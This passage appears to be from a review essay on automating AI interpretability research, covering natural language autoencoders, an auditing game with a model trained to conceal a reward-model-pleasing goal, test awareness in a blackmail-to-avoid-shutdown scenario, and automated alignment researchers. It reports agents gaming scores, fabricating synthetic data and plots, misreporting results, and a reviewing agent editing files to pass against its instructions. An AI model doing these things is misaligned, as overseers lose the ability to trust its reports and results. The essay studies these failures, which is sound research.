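Anthropic's researchers checked their main findings by other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of Claude's activation at the end of that line, before Claude had written anything, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting activations, and added it to Claude's activation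 at that point. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Pushing Claude towards the word "mouse" might also make it write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Claude was asked for an odd number, but its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering Claude with the difference made odd answers more common, although the edit contained no numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this ties the activation to Claude's choice, but think the activation could just as easily be a representation of the instructions as a belief. The behaviour was also fragile,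 and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

The language-switching case is more convincing because the confirming evidence came from the training data, not the model's activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

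The NLAs also produced evidence that Claude can represent a situation as a test without saying so. This matters because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and wrote nothing about a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this by taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, but under 1% on real conversations. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those Claude never mentioned being tested.

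Nobody can observe what Claude took the situation to be, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Steering Claude towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered the rate as expected, and rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to lower it. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing only that a prompt looks artificial would respond in the same way. The rates are useful only for comparison, because checking more tokens could have raised them but not lowered them. In the blackmail test, Claude mentioned its suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, apparently because few of the 50 tokens checked were near the passage where Claude mentioned it.

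### The auditing game

The most demanding test was a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which an auditor must find the motive behind a model's odd habits. The model is the Claude variant with the concealed goal of pleasing reward models, which are automated scorers. To make it, the researchers first trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

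In the NLA version, the auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, in some runs, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search through the training data. It won if its report showed that the model knew its habits matched documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

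That is a large relative improvement, but the agents with an NLA still missed the motive in at least 85% of runs. The win rates don't show how often such an agent would accuse a model with no hidden motive. The researchers had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but could have favoured the new tool. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the fictional study so quickly that the NLA added nothing.

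The choice of layer would also be hard to copy in a real audit, because an auditor who didn't know what to look for wouldn't know which layer to read. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

The second is that the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also been trained on the Oxford documents. It may have taken the motive from the activation, or the activation may only have prompted it to recall the study from its own weights. This makes little difference for catching the hidden motive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as drawing out what the model knows. But it matters for the claim that the description reports what the audited model was computing at that moment. Jakkli and colleagues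 met the same difficulty with the Chinese models.

### False claims, and which ones people can catch

Many of the claims in NLA descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's finding that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. A passage about Korean historical records, for example, might produce a description that names a source the passage never mentions. The Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than the 0.70 of the Qwen NLA that was right only 7.6% of the time, so FVE is also a poor guide to which of two NLAs is right more often.

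Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs that a claim is reliable. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. They advise users to look for repeated themes and treat each one as a hypothesis to test by other means.

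All these figures measure claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning are the reason for using an NLA, but they can't be checked this way. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to confirm findings by other means is easiest to follow where it is least needed. In the Russian case, researchers could look for bad training data, but for a hidden aim in an ordinary model there may be no comparable evidence to look for. For the bootstrapping argument, this means that activation readers make it much easier to produce explanations but not to catch the important errors in them.

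The paper lists other limits. The verbaliser is itself a black box, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which claim, and it may draw inferences that go beyond the activation. It describes what one layer represents at one point but doesn't explain the algorithm, as circuit analysis tries to do. Some information, such as the trigger for a planted hidden behaviour, may also be in a form that a model cannot put into words.

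NLAs also take a lot of computation to train and use. The main training stage for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which are common in audits.

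### Does more training make a reader more useful?

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained new NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B to find out which abilities improve. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the FVE and the detection of secret words kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at identifying the period of an old book and at naming the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing think such information probably contributes little to reconstruction, so other content displaced it.

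They also tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vaguer. Limiting the reward to a short final phase made the checkable claims considerably more accurate with little loss elsewhere. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so this reward does not cover claims about the model's reasoning.

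One of their results counts against the view that NLAs merely recover the text. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language from the NLA's descriptions than from the document, under almost every wording of the question. Some of this skill may have come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that wrote the summaries for the warm start. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either the descriptions or the document, so a more capable model reading the document would have been a better tool for these questions.

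Bazzani and Mossing gave one NLA the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions began to quote the document, copying an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for the normal version. A reconstructor given only the document's last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. The full NLA reached about 0.8, so much of its score could be reached from the text alone.

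Questions about causes were the hardest. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after a marker had pointed to the wrong option. The NLA's description had to show whether the marker caused the mistake or Qwen would have made it anyway. Neither longer training nor any of the redesigns helped. Bazzani and Mossing note that Karvonen and others found something related: NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A single activation may not contain the answer, since it records what happened on one input and the question is about what would have happened on another.

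### Reading weights instead of activations

An activation reader works only on inputs that somebody thinks to try. A model's weights determine its behaviour on every input, so several groups have tried to read the weights instead, usually starting with the changes that fine-tuning makes. A common form of fine-tuning, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices, *BA*. Doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* gives the same product, so different pairs of matrices can represent the same change. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each change to a single standard form and then predicts properties of the fine-tuned model, including how well it performs, without running it. The system chooses among known categories, so it could not describe a behaviour nobody had listed.

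*Imprint Reader* (2026) presents a reader that describes in free text the knowledge or behaviour that a change to the weights has added. Its training also includes unchanged weights and random changes as controls. The evaluation counts a success if at least one of 100 attempts communicates the right content. This standard is generous, since a reader that is right 3% of the time would pass about 95% of such tests (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An auditor who didn't already know the answer also could not tell which attempt to believe.

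Simpler tools have a similar problem. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and translated the strongest directions in each model's fine-tuning changes into words. Most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one direction, but this happened for every fine-tuned model because there were so many layers and directions to search. Finding an expected word therefore revealed little about what a particular model had learned.

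## Can AI systems do interpretability research and invent new methods?

The agents that explained circuits used activation patching and other methods that people had invented. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* also uses existing methods. It searches for features as well as labelling them, but the features come from existing sparse autoencoders. Agents like these add labour but no new methods, and the strong form of the bootstrapping argument also needs models that can find better methods, as people did when they moved from neurons to features.

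### Applying a method that people invented

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use an existing tool. An agent is given a concept and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. If the concept is the Portuguese language, the agent might write sentences in Portuguese and English sentences about Portuguese, then look for a feature that is active only on the first set.

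The researchers repeated this for 20 concepts and compared the agents' choices with features that experts had chosen. "Rank" measures how prominent the feature is on texts that express the concept, relative to the expert's feature. "Selectivity" measures how well the feature separates those texts from others. "Steering" measures how much more of the concept appears in Gemma's output when the feature is turned up. The table shows the experts and four of the ten agents.

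| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the experts on selectivity, but their features had only about half as much effect on what Gemma wrote. The test may exaggerate this gap. The agents could measure only activations during the search, so they had to pick a feature without testing its effect on Gemma's writing, while some of the expert features came from public presets for steering. But the agents also often misread their own measurements, which the set-up is less likely to explain. Overall scores correlated strongly with the models' general capability (rank correlation 0.80), so later models will probably do better.

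### Improving the method itself

The closest example of an agent inventing an interpretability method is in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026. A researcher gave Claude Opus 4.6 a synthetic benchmark, whose activations are built from about 16,000 known features, and asked it to make sparse autoencoders better at detecting those features. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, trained an autoencoder and wrote up the result. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, matching a classifier trained on the right answers.

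Claude took one of its improvements from a 2010 paper describing an algorithm the researcher had never heard of. An ordinary sparse autoencoder uses a single pass to identify which features are present, whereas Claude's version makes a first estimate and refines it over a few more steps. Many of the other ideas came from the researcher's hints or existing code.

The improvements may not carry over to real language models. In those models, the refinement step failed at its original strength, and at lower strengths the researcher could not distinguish its effect from noise. Testing a single change properly could cost more than $1,000. Claude also made mistakes that a careful researcher would have caught. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work.

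An agent that tries enough ideas will also find some that score well by luck. A commenter on the post described this problem in research on probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations), where a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness". The author agreed that some of Claude's gains were probably noise, but thought the approach was worthwhile if one idea in ten was good.

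*Agentic-imodels* (2026) also has a coding agent invent something, but it invents a new model that is easy to read, which does not help explain a large network that already exists. The agent repeatedly rewrites a type of model that predicts numbers from tables, aiming for accurate predictions and a printed description that a language model can use to answer questions about the fitted model.

### A reward for inventing better methods

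Both of these agents had a score to improve. Neel Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that human researchers need something similar, because they can very easily fool themselves about whether a finding is true, and even a true finding may be useless. He recommends testing findings on objective tasks that stand in for the goals researchers care about.

A proposal from 2025 would use such tasks to train models to invent interpretability methods. A candidate method *I* first studies a subject model *M*, without knowing which tasks will follow, and produces some account of it, *I*(*M*). This could be a dictionary of features or something nobody has thought of yet. A separate agent then does prediction tasks about *M* twice, once with *I*(*M*) and once without. The reward is

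*R* = average over held-out tasks of *R*ₜ(gain in accuracy, computation saved).

One task might be to predict which of 1,000 training examples would improve *M* most. Researchers can find the answer by training on each example in turn. This takes a lot of computation, but they only have to do it once to grade any number of methods. If the agent normally needs 100 units of computation to make a good prediction but only 10 with *I*(*M*), the method gets a high reward. The inventing agent never sees the tasks used for grading, so its method has to reveal something general about how *M* works to do well, and a trick that works on only one task earns little reward.

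The case for this plan depends on three claims: (1) good interpretability methods make such predictions possible with fewer resources than studying the model's behaviour alone, (2) researchers can write enough suitable tasks (about 25 might be sufficient) before interpretability advances further, and (3) training on the reward leads to useful methods.

The proposal also gives credences for what would happen if the training produced algorithms far better than any that people have developed:

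| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into concepts people understand | 5% |
| General structures, like improved features or circuits, that account for much of the network's performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools that offers no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that study only behaviour do better than interpretability | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

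Only the first two outcomes, with a combined credence of 40%, would give people a general account of the network. In the others, the training could meet its objective without helping anyone understand the network.

The proposal estimates with 66% confidence that interpretability research will be automated between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that developing new approaches requires an AI system that can do tasks that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 100 to 250 days. The doubling time draws on work by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person.

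METR's 2026 measurements are at or beyond the fast end of this range. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes about 1.3 doublings, and going to 1,000 takes about six. At 100 to 250 days per doubling, reaching those lengths would take between four months and four years, which fits the forecast fairly well. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and nobody knows how to convert the months behind an interpretability paper into a task length. The forecast also assumes that AI systems that can do long tasks can do open-ended research.

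The proposal covers only problems with a well-specified objective that software can check, so its scope is narrower than its forecast might suggest. If a language model judged the methods instead, training would teach the inventing agent to exploit the judge's biases. Nobody can write down in advance the right measure for questions such as whether a model seeks power, and a method trained on checkable tasks might not transfer to them. For example, if a model pursued a hidden goal over much longer stretches of text than any in the training tasks, training would have done little to teach the method to pick out the structures that represent that goal.

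### What agents achieve when there is a score

Anthropic has tried this kind of research on other alignment problems. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

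If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a direction in the strong model's activations that corresponds to truth and used it to decide which labels to trust. Agents can therefore combine interpretability techniques with other ideas to improve a score.

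The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some changed one uncertain answer at a time and used the difference in score to work out the correct label. In the coding version of the task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they needed neither model. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment.

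The best method also worked on mathematics and code problems, but another worked on mathematics and not code. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Designing evaluations is harder for interpretability than for the problem they studied, which had correct labels. Wrong explanations can get high scores on the available measures, as with the natural language autoencoder whose descriptions were almost all false. An agent that optimised such a score for 800 hours would probably find many more wrong explanations that score well.

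*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed training methods for small models and tested each with about 30 minutes of training. For every benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

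The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

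Most of the agents' work was closer to applying known methods than to inventing new ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier research. Requiring more novel proposals led to a better outcome for power seeking but a worse one for sycophancy in a separate audit. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), usually because the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

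One experiment comes closer to bootstrapping, because the helper was about as capable as the model it worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was optimising this score directly, and the audit covered only the ten known problems. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a model can help fix known faults in a stronger one, but it doesn't show that the model can find or explain unknown ones.

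### What agents achieve when there is no score

AI companies' claims about how much of their research AI does are hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Anthropic has pointed to Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct test. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked its authors to review the results as they would a conference submission.

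Both questions were close to interpretability. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data, and the agent looked for signals of this in the model's internals. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model calls, and rented processors for experiments.

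The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged the processors and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors found their initial hypotheses reasonable. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the paper on the table question, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could exist, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called "a huge leap".

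Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what would count as a good answer.
- They did not find creative ways around flaws in their research design.
- They did not abandon approaches that were failing.
- They managed time and money badly, leaving more than half of the model budget unspent.
- They lost track of their instructions.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems in the agents' papers that human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not hide or misrepresent results, so the failures seem to come from poor judgement.

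Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a rerun of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so the result does not depend on one model. The evidence so far suggests that agents can search effectively for a better method once somebody has defined "better", but are poor at defining it themselves.

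### Who reviews the research?

The interpretability company Goodfire had similar experiences in 2025. Its *You and Your Research Agent* reports that its agent, given a model of DNA, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of *E. coli*, found a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already published. In another trial run, the agent found a way to reduce unwanted memorisation in an image model by removing weights.

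But Goodfire found its agents too optimistic. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might generate synthetic data and plot the trend it expected. Agents described weak results as meaningful, and some accepted a score of 100% that came from an error in their code. People have to check research findings because there is no equivalent of the tests developers run to see whether a program works. Goodfire reports that this checking has become the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

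In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and computing power, and interventions can test many of the claims. He thinks the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting experiments rather than running them. For example, agents had claimed to remove components and measure the effect when their code did neither.

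His group therefore built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews interpretability research by reading the report, running the code and testing whether the findings extend to new cases. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 30 projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. In one attempt to replicate the Mary-and-John analysis, the research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it had found recovered −4.2% of the model's performance.

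MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they had missed. It reviewed most of the agents' projects in under 30 minutes each and people's projects in about an hour each, while human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project. When it didn't run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%.

That speed matters because agents produce so much work. A person taking 2.2 hours per method would need about 3,500 hours, or one and three-quarter working years, to review the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' study. But the reviewing agent has some of the same weaknesses as the agents it reviews. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, although its instructions forbade this. Three of the paper's authors did the human reviews used for comparison, with only one reviewer per project,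 so those reviews are a limited standard of accuracy.

The 20 problems that only people found included errors of interpretation, such as reporting a result from one translation task as an average over several. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes missed by both people and agents could leave developers falsely confident that a model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Comparing an AI reviewer with human reviewers cannot reveal how many mistakes both miss. Chenhao Tan said his group did not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent.

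## Can a model explain itself, or a model stronger than itself?

The newest model has no stronger model to explain it, so the bootstrapping argument needs the explainer to be a copy, a rival of similar ability or a weaker model. One objection is that this is impossible in principle, because an explainer no larger than its subject cannot hold a complete representation of it.

### Size and self-reference

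A counting argument supports the objection. If a network's weights take up *N* bits, there are 2*ᴺ* possible networks of that size, and telling them all apart takes at least *N* bits of memory. A copy of the network has exactly *N* bits of weights, so storing a full description of the original would use all of them and leave no room for the skills needed to explain it.

The arithmetic is right, but an explainer doesn't have to memorise its subject. Interpretability agents leave the weights on disk and look up the activations they need, as a programmer can debug a program too long to memorise.

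A system can contain a complete description of itself. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own source code, though printing the code is not the same as explaining it. The same method works in English, as in this instruction: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. The quoted text is used twice, once as an instruction and once as text to copy, so the description doesn't need to contain another description of itself, and so on without end.

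Self-reference limits prediction. Suppose a program *P* could correctly predict whether any given program will answer "yes" or "no". Then a program *D* could obtain its own code, as a quine does, run *P* on it, and answer the opposite of what *P* predicts, so *P* would be wrong about *D*. A model has the same problem when asked to answer "yes" exactly when it predicts that it will answer "no". An outside observer with enough computing power can still predict that model's answer by running it, as long as the model doesn't see the prediction.

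This rules out perfect self-prediction in general, but the obstacle arises only where the behaviour depends on the prediction. It does not stop a model from explaining how it completes a sentence about Mary and John. Such an explanation is partial and compressed, and an explainer can produce it one component at a time.

Time is a more practical constraint. A model that predicts its answer by simulating itself has to repeat the original computation and then describe the result within the same number of layers. This would probably work for short answers and fail for long ones.

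### Does a stronger subject need a stronger explainer?

Even if a model can explain an equally strong or stronger model, explaining more capable models might take more skill, because they may use more sophisticated algorithms. Similarly, a listener who struggles to follow the argument "if A, then B" may hear "A and B", or only "B", and miss how A leads to B.

One reply is to break the hard step into easier ones. A listener who can't understand "if A, then B" may still understand "not A". Once "not A" is familiar, the explainer can call it C and teach the listener "C or B", which is true in exactly the same cases as "if A, then B". This is slow, but it works, and a network's layers may already divide the computation into such steps.

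I̶t is easy to overlook that the teacher in this example understood the whole argument before choosing C.

In interpretability, nobody starts with that understanding, and a weak explainer may never find a useful C. The reply therefore shows that small steps exist, but it doesn't show that a weaker model would find them.

### Concepts that the explainer or the reader lacks

A stronger model may also use concepts that its explainer doesn't have. A copy of the model avoids this problem because it has the same concepts, but the person reading the explanation may still lack them. Explainers learn their vocabulary from text that people wrote, so they will tend to substitute the nearest familiar word. Suppose a medical model has a feature for patients with a condition that no doctor has identified. The label "fatigue in middle-aged patients" might fit most of the texts that activate the feature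 without identifying the condition.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, treats this as a training problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. A thief might take the diamond and fool the cameras in a way the system represents internally but people would not recognise. The developers want to train a "reporter" to predict whether the diamond is still there by reading the system's internals. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the system represents into human terms. Another predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Both answer correctly in training, and they give different answers only when the person is mistaken, which is when the developers need the reporter.

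Some encouraging evidence from chess suggests that people can learn a model's concepts. In work first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations and discarded any that an earlier, weaker version of the network couldn't learn from examples or that looked typical of human play. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

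The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without anyone having to put them into words. They showed what they had learned by finding AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not studied. But there were only four players, and practice on hard puzzles could account for some of their improvement. Chess also suits this kind of teaching unusually well, because the grandmasters had spent their lives on the game and every puzzle had an answer in the program's preferred move. Teaching experts one concept at a time would be impractical for a dictionary of 34 million features, though it might be worthwhile for the few that matter most.

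### Can a model predict its own answers better than an outsider can?

A copy of a model is no more capable than the model it is explaining, but it might have an advantage that makes up for this. According to the privileged access hypothesis, a model can report facts about its own internals that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. Barez and colleagues list this among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

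In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a behavioural version of it. They asked models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character of their completion of "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then compared the two on new datasets.

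Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

These figures also bear on whether a stronger subject needs a stronger explainer. GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama less well than Llama predicted GPT-4o. On this task, being a different model from the subject reduced accuracy much more than being weaker than the subject did. The questions were simple, though, so greater capability may have had little chance to help.

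The self-predictions also shifted when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no questions about its own behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Similarly, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that as a model's behaviour drifted, its self-predictions fitted the new behaviour better than they fitted the fixed answers used to train them.

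Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To predict the second character of its response, for example, it would compute the response and then read off that character, all in one pass through its layers. This would explain how a model trained only on its single most likely answer also learned roughly how likely its other answers were. It would also explain why models could not predict the length of their responses, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in their own story, since a single pass has room to simulate only a word or two.

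The practical value is limited for now. Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer, and anyone who wants to know what a model would write can run it.

### Training a copy to explain activations

Self-knowledge would be more useful for explaining a model's activations, because running the model doesn't reveal what they mean. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models to answer three kinds of question: what a feature responds to, what happens when researchers patch an activation, and which parts of the input affect the answer. They fine-tuned a copy of the subject model and left the original unchanged, so strictly speaking the model isn't explaining itself.

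For the first kind, they inserted a feature's direction into the explainer in place of a word and trained it to produce the label given to that feature in Neuronpedia, a public library. The model being explained was Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, "Label match" is a judge model's rating of how closely the explainer's label agrees with the library's. The other columns are simulation scores, multiplied by 100. They trained the explainers only on features, but also tested them on whole activations and differences between two activations.

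| Explainer | Label match | Features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copy without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The copy did far better on whole activations than Qwen or the much larger Llama 70B. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family as the subject, did as well as the copy. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

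The two rows for Llama 70B support this reading. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the subject's, so it needs a converter to take in the subject's activations. When Li and colleagues started the converter from random values, the score on whole activations was 12.6. It rose to 33.8 when they first trained the converter to turn the subject's activations into the ones Llama 70B would have on the same text. Even after its training, Qwen did worse on whole activations than a copy with no training. Much of what looks like self-knowledge here may be the ability to read a familiar format, and a better converter might give other models more of that ability.

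If a related model can explain a new model as well as a copy of the new model can, this could help bootstrapping, because developers could train an older, better-understood model from the same family to do the explaining. It is unclear whether this would work for less similar models. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are very close, and a full change of generation might alter the activations much more.

For the other two kinds of question, the subject was Qwen3 8B. In the patching task, the explainer had to predict whether replacing one of the subject's activations with one from a different prompt would change its answer, and to what. For example, the prompt might be "Paris is the capital of" and the new activation might come from "Rome is the capital of". A trained copy of the subject got both parts right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0% for an untrained copy.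 In the input task, the subject answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what would happen without the hint. The trained copy scored 83.4%, the trained Llama 58.1% and the untrained copy 8.9%.

These two tasks partly avoid the problem in the diamond example. The right answers come from running an experiment on the network, so an explainer that reported what a person would expect would be marked wrong whenever the person was wrong. The feature labels don't have this safeguard, because other language models wrote them.

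Li and colleagues also found that copies learn from fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features (1,024 per layer), the copy reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on the four measures in the table, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%. The 89% is less impressive because it represents a score of about 44 on whole activations, where the untrained copy already scored 43 (although taking the best of five attempts raised that baseline). On label match, 71% of the final score is about 54, well above the untrained copy's 40, so a small set of examples did teach the copy to write labels. Since labels are expensive to produce, needing fewer of them could matter in practice.

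### Explanations of ordinary decisions

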